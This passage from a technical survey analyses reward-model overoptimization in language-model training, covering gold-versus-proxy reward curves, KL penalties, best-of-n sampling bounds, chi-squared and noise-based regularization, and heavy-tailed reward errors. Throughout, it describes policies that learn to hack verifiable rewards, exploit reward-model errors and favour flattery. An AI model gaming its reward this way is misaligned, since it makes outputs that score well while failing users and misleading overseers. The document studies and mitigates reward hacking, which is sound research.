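Ordinary gradients may not protect a network against rare exploits, because an exploit learned on one prompt can spread to others. The calculation leaves this out by giving each response its own logit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this spread in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. With plain gradient steps, the hack fraction of a policy that shared parameters across prompts rose from 0.051 to 1.000 over the range of settings tested, and its accuracy fell from 0.926 to zero. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt always stayed below its base model's hack fraction. At the favorable end of the range,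 sharing parameters reduced hacking.

Reference resets, in which developers replace the reference policy with the current policy during training, are another hint that the training route matters. On the central path, k converged rounds at penalty β would produce the same policy as one run at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that resets lead language models to flatter regions of parameter space, where the reward model is more accurate. The logit formula does not include the network's parameters, so it has no such regions, which suggests that this benefit comes from how the network trains.

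### The founding measurement

Measuring the rise and fall of true reward in real training takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold reward. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as the preferred one, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons and kept 10 percent for validation.

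The policies were GPT-3 models that had learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. Most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters, and some used one with 6 billion. The researchers optimized them against the proxies with PPO (without a KL penalty in all but one set of runs) and with best-of-n sampling for n up to 60,000. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

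Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × ( a − b d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × ( a − b ln d )

(They call the coefficients α and β; this report uses a and b to avoid confusion with the penalty coefficient.) They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but an alternative with a finite slope there extrapolated substantially worse.

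The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The curve returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak's distance. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence there is 4 times its value at the peak.

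For reinforcement learning, the derivative of the gold reward with respect to d is a − b ln d − b. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where d is e times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4) times as large.

Each curve has a fixed shape when distance and height are measured relative to its peak. The table shows the gain in gold reward as a share of the highest gain.

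| KL as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |

Misjudging the best KL divergence by a factor of two loses at most 17 percent of the possible gain on either curve. These numbers follow from the fitted formulas, and other errors in a reward model can produce curves with other shapes. In the three-response example, the true reward along the logit path returns to its starting value at about 3.4 times the KL divergence where it peaks.

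PPO moves away from the starting policy much faster, so the flatter curve for reinforcement learning doesn't make it safer. In the runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that pattern continues, the gold reward returns to its starting value after about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to peak.

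Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

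### What moved the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for every size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew. A smaller *b* moves the peak in true reward to a larger KL divergence, and also raises the peak if it lies beyond one nat.

More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the result a lot, while training for four passes over the same data made no difference.

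The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner than the smaller one. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This comparison involved only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

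The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling selected the answer "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a confused description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

Plain noise in the proxy doesn't explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then responses with a higher proxy reward always have a higher gold reward on average. The gain is merely smaller than the proxy promises, by the factor

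variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model still gives higher scores to longer answers when the extra length no longer helps. The exploit in the three-response example is an error of this kind.

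Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also implies that retraining the reward model helps. Suppose developers train k reward models in turn, and each covers a distance d/k with the same coefficients. The total true reward gained is then d × ( a − b ln d + b ln k ), which is b d ln k more than a single round covering the whole distance d. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the formula does not hold at short distances.

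### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the penalty in effect stopped the run early. They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO.

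On the central path, a run with penalty β and an unpenalized run stopped at ηT = 1/β end at the same policy, so their gold rewards and proxy rewards should both match. At the same KL divergence, the gold rewards did match, but the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward and therefore a wider gap between proxy and gold reward. The logit policy has the highest proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence, so the unpenalized runs must have been off the central path.

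PPO may explain part of the result. Its updates discourage large moves away from the most recent policy, which slows the drift from the starting policy even when the explicit penalty is zero. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and that they do not know why. A penalty that only stops a run early can still be useful to a developer who cannot observe the true reward and so doesn't know when to stop, because the penalty at least makes the run settle somewhere.

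### The same number of steps, a different response

A rule such as "stop after 1,000 steps" does not fix how strongly a policy responds to its reward model. If we halve every proxy reward in the three-response example, exponentiated gradient ascent needs 20 steps to reach the policy it used to reach in 10, so stopping at step 20 gives a true reward of 0.142 instead of −0.63. The reward model still ranks the responses in the same order, so an accuracy benchmark would show no change.

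An overall change of scale is easy to correct. Gao and colleagues note that Adam, the usual optimizer, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common replacement for PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation.

Training can be slow when the reward model barely distinguishes between the responses a policy tends to give. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time gradient-based training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. When the policy's probable responses all have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to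 zero, and the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

The bound also applies to the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, after putting all the scores on the same scale. The learned reward models had reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers also built a reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training on this model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training the order can reverse, because the gold reward levels off sooner under a proxy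 and may then decline.

Across these reward models, the variance correlated with the increase in proxy reward after one epoch at 0.98. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase in gold reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train some starting policies faster than a second reward model does, and others more slowly. They found such reversals among publicly available models. Comparisons of exploitability at a fixed number of steps are therefore hard to interpret, since a reward model may look robust only because the policy has hardly responded to it yet.

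### Later measurements

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the setup of Gao and colleagues to study how the achievable gain depends on the number M of preference comparisons. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion.

Part of the answer follows from the logit policy's optimality. For any policy within K nats of the reference and any β, the expected true reward is at most

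βK + β ln E_ref[ exp( t/β ) ],

where t is the true reward. If t is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most βK + σ²/(2β), and the best choice of β turns this into σ√(2K). That accounts for the square root of KL divergence in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.

The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among these. If p is the probability that a response is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

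gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln( 1 + 2pM ) } ).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second limit is 13.3 nats, and optimizing beyond that cannot raise the bound. Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the bound by only 10 percent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their bound is an upper limit, so it explains why gains stop but not why the true reward falls.

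Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a curve in ln M explained 99.0 percent, while √M and M fitted far worse. Reweighting samples by the logit formula gave nearly the same results as best-of-n, and the pattern held when about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They trained no policies, so they have not shown that PPO or GRPO follows the same law.

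For trained policies, the evidence is mostly about the shape of the curve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found the same qualitative trade-off when training legal reasoning models with GRPO. The policy switched to a different kind of output, so the decline was not simply a loss of ability. *RePO* (2025), which presents a method for preference training without a reference model, fitted the functional form from Gao and colleagues to win rates judged by GPT-4. It used the average reward margin during training in place of the KL divergence, and reports an accurate fit. But a curve with two free coefficients and one hump can fit many kinds of rise and fall, so the good fit is weak evidence about the cause.

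An imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly and does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues derive conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls before it rises.

Gao and colleagues also suggested that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give reason to doubt that accuracy on a fixed set of responses is enough to predict this robustness. They trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge creative writing, then used the judges to train policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more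 often with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with judges that answered directly reached a higher peak score under the same gold judge. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

### Training without a KL penalty

The first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β to meet it, as Lambert describes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Each update changed β by up to 2 percent, raising it when the policy had moved too far from the reference policy and lowering it when the policy had not moved far enough. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same distance from the reference policy. Developers later went back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty.

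According to Lambert, developers are also dropping the penalty when they train models to use tools over many turns. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

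These recipes mostly rely on verifiable rewards, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. A penalty can even be harmful with such rewards. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way*, training without a penalty had reduced hacking below the base model's level. Raising β to 0.3 undid this and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because it kept the policy close to the base model's mixture of honest solutions and hacks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* warns that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a learned reward model or a language model judge supplies the score.

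The newer recipes do restrict updates, but relative to the policy that generated the samples rather than the original model. In long tool-using runs, that policy can differ from the one in training because the software computes probabilities slightly differently or because the samples are a few updates old. Several recipes therefore ignore tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. Like clipping, this restrains each update but doesn't limit the total distance from the original model. Even if clipping held the probability of a whole response to a 20 percent increase per update, the probability of the exploit in the three-response example could rise from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent in 38 updates.

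## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling limits how far a model can move from the reference policy, whatever the reward model's scores. It returns the highest-scoring of n samples from the reference policy, and a response that this policy hardly ever gives will rarely be among them.

### The factor-n bound

Let F(y) be the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than response y, and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The sampler's choice scores no higher than y exactly when all n samples do, which has probability F(y)^n. If no two responses have the same score, the probability of returning y is therefore

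π_n(y) = F(y)^n − G(y)^n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula and bases most of its results on it. When several responses share a score, the formula gives their combined probability, which best-of-n sampling divides among them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

The reference probability of y is F(y) − G(y), and the formula factors into

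π_n(y) = ref(y) × ( F^(n−1) + F^(n−2) G + … + G^(n−1) ).

Each of the n terms in the bracket is at most one, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The same limit applies to any set of responses. If a reference sample is an exploit with probability p, then at least one of n samples is an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. The sampler cannot return an exploit with higher probability than this, however much the reward model overrates exploits.

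In the three-response example, the exploit has the highest score, so the sampler returns it whenever it turns up.

| n | Probability of good response | Probability of exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.641 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 27 | 0.915 | 0.027 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| 1000 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 2.26 | −2.79 |

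As n grows, true reward rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' measurements. It peaks at n = 27 and falls below the reference policy's at n = 164. The peak is more than five times 0.146, the highest true reward that any KL penalty achieves in this example. Ten samples usually include the good response and rarely include the exploit.

Developers can use the factor-n bound without knowing in advance what the exploits look like. If people read 3,000 reference samples and find no exploit, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of reference samples are exploits. Best-of-10 then returns an exploit at most 1 percent of the time on similar prompts. This requires readers who can recognize an exploit. The bound also gives little protection against common faults. If 5 percent of reference samples flatter the user and the reward model scores flattery highly,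 best-of-10 can flatter 40 percent of the time.

Repeated rounds also weaken the protection. Some developers fine-tune a model on best-of-n outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the best-of-10 distribution perfectly, best-of-10 sampling from it would equal best-of-100 from the original, and a third round would equal best-of-1000.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

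Suppose that the reference policy has so many possible responses that the same one never turns up twice, and that no two have the same score. A reference sample's percentile u = F(y) is then uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density n u^(n−1), so

KL(π_n ‖ ref) = E[ ln( n u^(n−1) ) ] = ln n + (n − 1) E[ ln u ],

where the averages are over the sampler's output. Under this density ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly: 1.40 nats at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1000.

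Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound because samples can repeat. In their simplest counterexample, with two equally likely responses, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. In the three-response example, the true values are 0.89, 2.44 and 4.56 nats. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is well below one, which is plausible for long texts. For a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at about 20 samples.

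The same reasoning limits the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the sampler's output above a fresh reference sample. The fresh sample and the sampler's n candidates make n + 1 samples, each equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is at most n/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence. That result concerns rankings and does not apply to average scores. In the example, the logit policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 has β ≈ 0.54. It has a higher average proxy reward than best-of-10 (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower win rate (71 percent against 78, with ties counting half). Its true reward is −0.38, against 0.59 for best-of-10. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference can therefore differ greatly in how much they exploit the reward model.

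### Ranking instead of magnitude

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. When the exploit's proxy reward rises from 3 to 10, best-of-10 still returns it 1 percent of the time, but the logit response at β = 1 returns it 95 percent of the time, up from 1.7 percent.

This insensitivity to magnitude can also do harm. If the exploit's score is lowered to 1.001, barely above that of the good response, the logit response at β = 1 produces the exploit only 0.2 percent of the time, while best-of-1000 returns it 63 percent of the time. Best-of-n is therefore less safe than the logit response when the reward model misranks responses with similar scores, though it is safer when the model wildly overrates a few rare responses.

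Best-of-n is nevertheless a logit response to a different reward. When samples never repeat or tie, its distribution is

π_n(y) = ref(y) × n × exp( (n − 1) ln F(y) ).

The best-of-n distribution follows the logit formula, with ln F(y) in place of the proxy reward and a penalty coefficient of 1/(n − 1). ln F(y) is at most zero, and the highest-scoring response reaches zero no matter how small its lead over the others. This upper limit matters most when reward errors have heavy tails.

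A related sampler, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, keeps drawing until a response reaches a cutoff score. If a reference sample reaches the cutoff with probability w, every acceptable response becomes 1/w times as likely and the sampler needs 1/w draws on average. In the example, a cutoff of 1 produces the good response 99 percent of the time and the exploit 1 percent, for an average true reward of 0.94. Any cutoff above 1 leaves only the exploit, with a true reward of −5. Best-of-n achieves better win rates at a given KL divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

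### Why regret can grow with n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze what happens to the true reward when the reward model is imperfect. They measure regret, which is the true reward of some comparison policy π* minus that of the sampler. Their bounds depend on two quantities besides n:

- The reward error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on reference samples.
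- The coverage coefficient C(π) = Σ π(y)² / ref(y) is the average, over a policy's own responses, of the factor by which the policy has raised their probability. It is 1 for the reference policy, and a small C(π*) means that the reference policy covers the comparison policy's responses well.

If both rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is large enough compared with C(π*), best-of-n has a regret of at most a constant times

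R × C(π*) × ln(R/ε) / n + √n × ε.

The part that shrinks with n comes from the risk that no sample is as good as the comparison policy's responses. The part that grows comes from the reward model's errors. For any policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under π ≤ √C(π) × ε.

Best-of-n sampling increases the probability of any response by at most a factor of n, so its coverage coefficient is at most n and its average error is at most √n × ε.

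A single rare mistake can come close to this limit. Suppose the reward model overrates only one response, which has reference probability 1/n, by √n × ε and scores all others correctly. The root-mean-square error is then ε. If the overrated response has the highest score, best-of-n returns it about 63 percent of the time. The three-response example has this form at n = 1000. The reward model overrates a response with reference probability 1/1000 by 8, so ε = 0.253 and the limit is √1000 × 0.253 = 8. The actual average error is 5.06.

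For such errors, the limit is much too high at small n. At n = 10 it is 0.80, while the average error is 0.08. At very large n the limit keeps growing, even though no policy can have a larger error than one that always returns the most overrated response.

Choosing n to balance the two parts of the bound gives a regret of order ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues compare this with a lower bound for all methods that use only reference samples, their probabilities and their scores. Every such method has a regret of at least √C(π*) × ε / 4 on some problem, because whatever policy it chooses, the true reward could differ from the proxy in the direction that favors the comparison policy. Halving the reward error halves this lower bound but reduces the best-of-n bound by only 37 percent.

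They also prove that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the slower rate is not an artifact of the analysis. The problem may depend on n, so no rule that sets n from ε and C(π*) alone can guarantee a faster rate. The theorem doesn't rule out doing better by tuning n on each problem against the true reward, where people can measure it.

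Best-of-n does better when the comparison policy raises no response's probability by more than a modest factor M. Setting n to about M × ln(R/ε) then brings the regret close to √M × ε. In the example, the policy that always gives the good response has M = 1/0.099 = 10.1. Adding 5 to all rewards to make them non-negative gives R = 8. With the unspecified constant set to one, the rule gives n = 35, where the true reward is 0.77, close to its peak.

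### Chi-squared regularization

The inequality for the average error suggests penalizing the coverage coefficient directly. That is what the chi-squared divergence does:

D(π ‖ ref) = ½ Σ ref(y) × ( π(y)/ref(y) − 1 )² = ½ ( C(π) − 1 ).

Some papers omit the ½ from the chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/ref(y) over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely, the penalty for that response is proportional to 6.9 under KL and to 1,000 under chi-squared. Moving half of the probability onto the exploit produces a KL divergence of 2.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 125. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, and no such limit holds in the other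 direction.

To find the best policy under this penalty, set the rates of change equal, as for the KL penalty. The result is

π(y) = ref(y) × max( 0, (r(y) − λ) / β ),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor on a response's probability now grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. Responses that score below λ disappear altogether.

In the example, the chi-squared policy with β = 0.1 gives the good response 97 percent of the time and the exploit 3 percent, for a true reward of 0.82. Raising the exploit's score from 3 to 10 increases its probability to about 10 percent. So unlike best-of-n, the policy is sensitive to the size of an error, but much less so than the logit response. A small enough β still leads to a low true reward, which is −0.25 at β = 0.01. Below β = 0.002, the policy gives only the exploit.

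The guarantee takes a few lines. A policy's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus √C(π) × ε. Since a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean,

√C(π) × ε ≤ β C(π)/2 + ε²/(2β).

Hence the true reward is at least the penalized objective minus β/2 + ε²/(2β), which is the same for every policy. Maximizing the objective maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. Comparing the optimum with π* then gives

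regret ≤ √C(π*) × ε + β C(π*)/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C(π*), the right side is 2 √C(π*) × ε, eight times the limit that applies to all methods. In the example, β is 0.08 and the true reward is guaranteed to be at least −0.61. The actual value is 0.79, far above this bound. Huang and colleagues note that no choice of β gives the KL penalty a comparable guarantee in general, because a policy can put a lot of probability on a rare error while increasing the KL divergence only modestly.

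InferenceTimePessimism applies the chi-squared penalty without training. It draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through samples one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β), and returns the first it accepts. β controls how strongly the method relies on the reward model, while n only has to be large enough for the procedure to work, roughly R/β. Simulating the logit response in the same way can take a number of samples exponential in R/β. The method's guarantee does not worsen as n grows, but true reward can still fall somewhat if it starts above the guaranteed level.

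Huang and colleagues tested both samplers on mathematics and science questions, where the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, relative to Mistral-7B's own answers. The smallest reward model is listed first, and the standard errors are about 2.

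| Reward model | Best-of-8192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | 4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | 63.7 | 53.2 |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model but reduced the gain with the strongest. For one question the researchers examined closely, ARMO-RM scored the best correct answers above every incorrect one, so a large n was safe and pessimism had no benefit.

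The comparison favors pessimism in one respect, because the researchers chose the best β for each task but kept n fixed at a very high value. With a well-chosen n, they report, the two methods performed similarly. They point out that right-or-wrong grading is a favorable case for best-of-n, since the ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor relative to the reference policy. Grading answers by degree of quality, as in judging a whole proof, could separate the methods more, but they did not test this at scale.

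### Random noise in the scores

Soft best-of-n replaces the strict choice of the highest score with a random one. As Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) describe in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, the sampler draws n responses and returns the i-th with probability

exp( r_i / β ) / Σ_j exp( r_j / β ).

They write β for the inverse of this temperature. As β goes to zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a random draw from the reference policy.

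Suppose the sampler adds independent Gumbel (extreme-value) noise with scale β to each sample's score and returns the sample with the highest total. This is equivalent to drawing one of the n samples with probability proportional to exp(score/β). It is quantal response in the original sense because the sampler, unlike a KL-trained policy, actually selects using noisy scores.

The reference policy enters the formula through the sampling. A response that is drawn m times gets m separate disturbances, and the highest of these is distributed like a single disturbance shifted up by β ln m. For large n, m is close to n × ref(y), so the sampling adds about β ln ref(y), plus a constant, to each response's reward. The β ln ref(y) term turns the ordinary logit formula into the one for language models. As n grows, soft best-of-n converges to the logit response with penalty coefficient β.

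The factor-n bound still applies at any finite n, because the sampler can only return outputs it has drawn. With the exploit's score raised to 10 and β at 1, soft best-of-n returns the exploit about 1 percent of the time at n = 10, about 61 percent at n = 1000, and about 94 percent at n = 10,000, close to the logit limit of 95 percent.

Aminian and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments, that smoothing reduces over-optimization, especially when the reward model is poor. Whether it helps depends on n. With the original scores and β = 1, smoothing raises the true reward from −2.79 to 0.14 at n = 1000 but lowers it from 0.43 to 0.15 at n = 100. It lowers the reward at n = 100 because the noise obscures the good response's 1-point lead over the ordinary one more than it obscures the exploit's 3-point lead.

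PrivBoN, the method in *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026), instead adds Gumbel noise to protect privacy. Someone who queries a best-of-n service many times might work out whether a particular person's judgments helped train the reward model. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, noise of scale β limits the change in any output's probability to a factor of exp(2Δ/β). The exponent is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy.

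The same noise limits exploitation, so they argue that privacy need not increase regret. Their regret bound has the same form as the chi-squared guarantee plus a term for finite n, and the best noise scale is again ε/√C(π*). With a reward error of 0.35, a coverage coefficient of 2 and Δ = 0.1, the best scale is about 0.25, which satisfies any privacy budget above 0.8. A developer with a looser budget should still add that much noise, because the smaller amount that privacy requires would let the sampler exploit more errors.

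The match with the chi-squared guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the reward model's errors on reference samples are normally distributed. The proof also needs these errors to be independent of the true reward, which the theorem does not state. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(error/β) shifts its mean by ε²/β, so the bound contains only this mild term. Rarer and larger errors could make the term exponentially larger. For the logit policy in the example, the formula predicts an average error of 0.06 at β = 1 and 0.13 at β = 0.5, but the actual values are 0.14 and 1.59. Jain and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that without normal errors the bound worsens and the simple threshold for free privacy no longer holds.

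Two of the growth rates in the main text do not match the proofs. One is the rate for the finite-n term, which the theorem gives as roughly R/√n. The proof multiplies this by an exponential factor of at least exp(R/β), which is mentioned in the discussion after the theorem. With R = 5 and β = 1, the term in the proof falls below 5, the largest possible regret, only when n exceeds about 350,000.

The other mismatch concerns the average error of ordinary best-of-n. The paper says this error grows without bound at the rate ε/ln n, but ε/ln n shrinks as n grows. The proof gives an upper limit of order ε√(ln n), from the expected maximum of n normal errors. An upper limit alone does not show growth, but the error does grow. The chosen response scores at least as high as the sample with the largest error, and true rewards lie between 0 and R. The chosen response's error is therefore at least the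 largest error minus R, which grows like √(ln n).

Even so, independent normal noise in the scores does not by itself make the true reward fall. Jain and colleagues attribute an eventual decline in true reward to best-of-n and observe one in their experiments, but their error model cannot produce it.

In those experiments, best-of-4096 with OASST lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K by 5.2 percent, while PrivBoN raised it by 0.3 percent. With LLAMA-RM, PrivBoN's noise reduced the gain from 7.6 to 6.9 percent. A variant that adds noise to the chi-squared method did slightly better than PrivBoN in both cases.

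Results of this kind can vary a lot between setups. On MMLU mathematics and chemistry questions, Jain and colleagues report that best-of-4096 with LLAMA-RM lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 12.7 percent. Huang and colleagues, whose setup they followed, had found a gain of 25.4 percent with best-of-8192. The difference in n probably doesn't explain this, since doubling n can at most double the probability of returning any given response. The two papers may have used different questions or versions of the models.

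## Reward errors with heavy tails

Independent normal noise in a reward model's scores only makes optimization less efficient, but very large errors can make optimization useless if they are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy, so a KL penalty cannot prevent this. They also test whether open reward models have such errors.

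### Heavy and light tails

Let p(x) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above x. The scores have a heavy tail if p(x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so that p(x) × exp(ax) grows without limit for every positive a. Lognormal, Pareto and Student's t distributions have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

The difference is large even at moderate scores. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 1.73, and about one sample in 940 exceeds 10. For a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, about one sample in 260 million does.

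### A very high score for almost no KL divergence

The proof picks a high threshold x and raises the probability of scoring above it from p to q, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on the same side of the threshold. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then

q ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Setting q = c/x raises the mean score by at least about c, because the extra responses all score above x. The KL divergence is at most about c × ln(1/p) / x. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than x, so the divergence goes to zero as x rises. Since c can be any positive number, the mean score can be arbitrarily high even when the divergence is close to zero.

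Both trends are visible in one example, where the scores follow a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and q is 1/√x.

| Threshold x | Reference probability of exceeding x | New probability | Mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 15 | 1.05 |
| 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.033 |
| 10⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

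If the scores were normal with the same standard deviation, 0.0045 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.16.

A larger penalty coefficient does not help. With β at 1,000, the four policies have penalized objective values of about −1,032, −69, 1,467 and 14,996, and the values keep growing further down the table. The objective has no maximum at any β. In the logit formula, Z is infinite, so the logit response does not exist and the guarantees built on Z give nothing. (The chi-squared penalty would keep the optimum finite here, since it only needs the scores to have a finite variance.)

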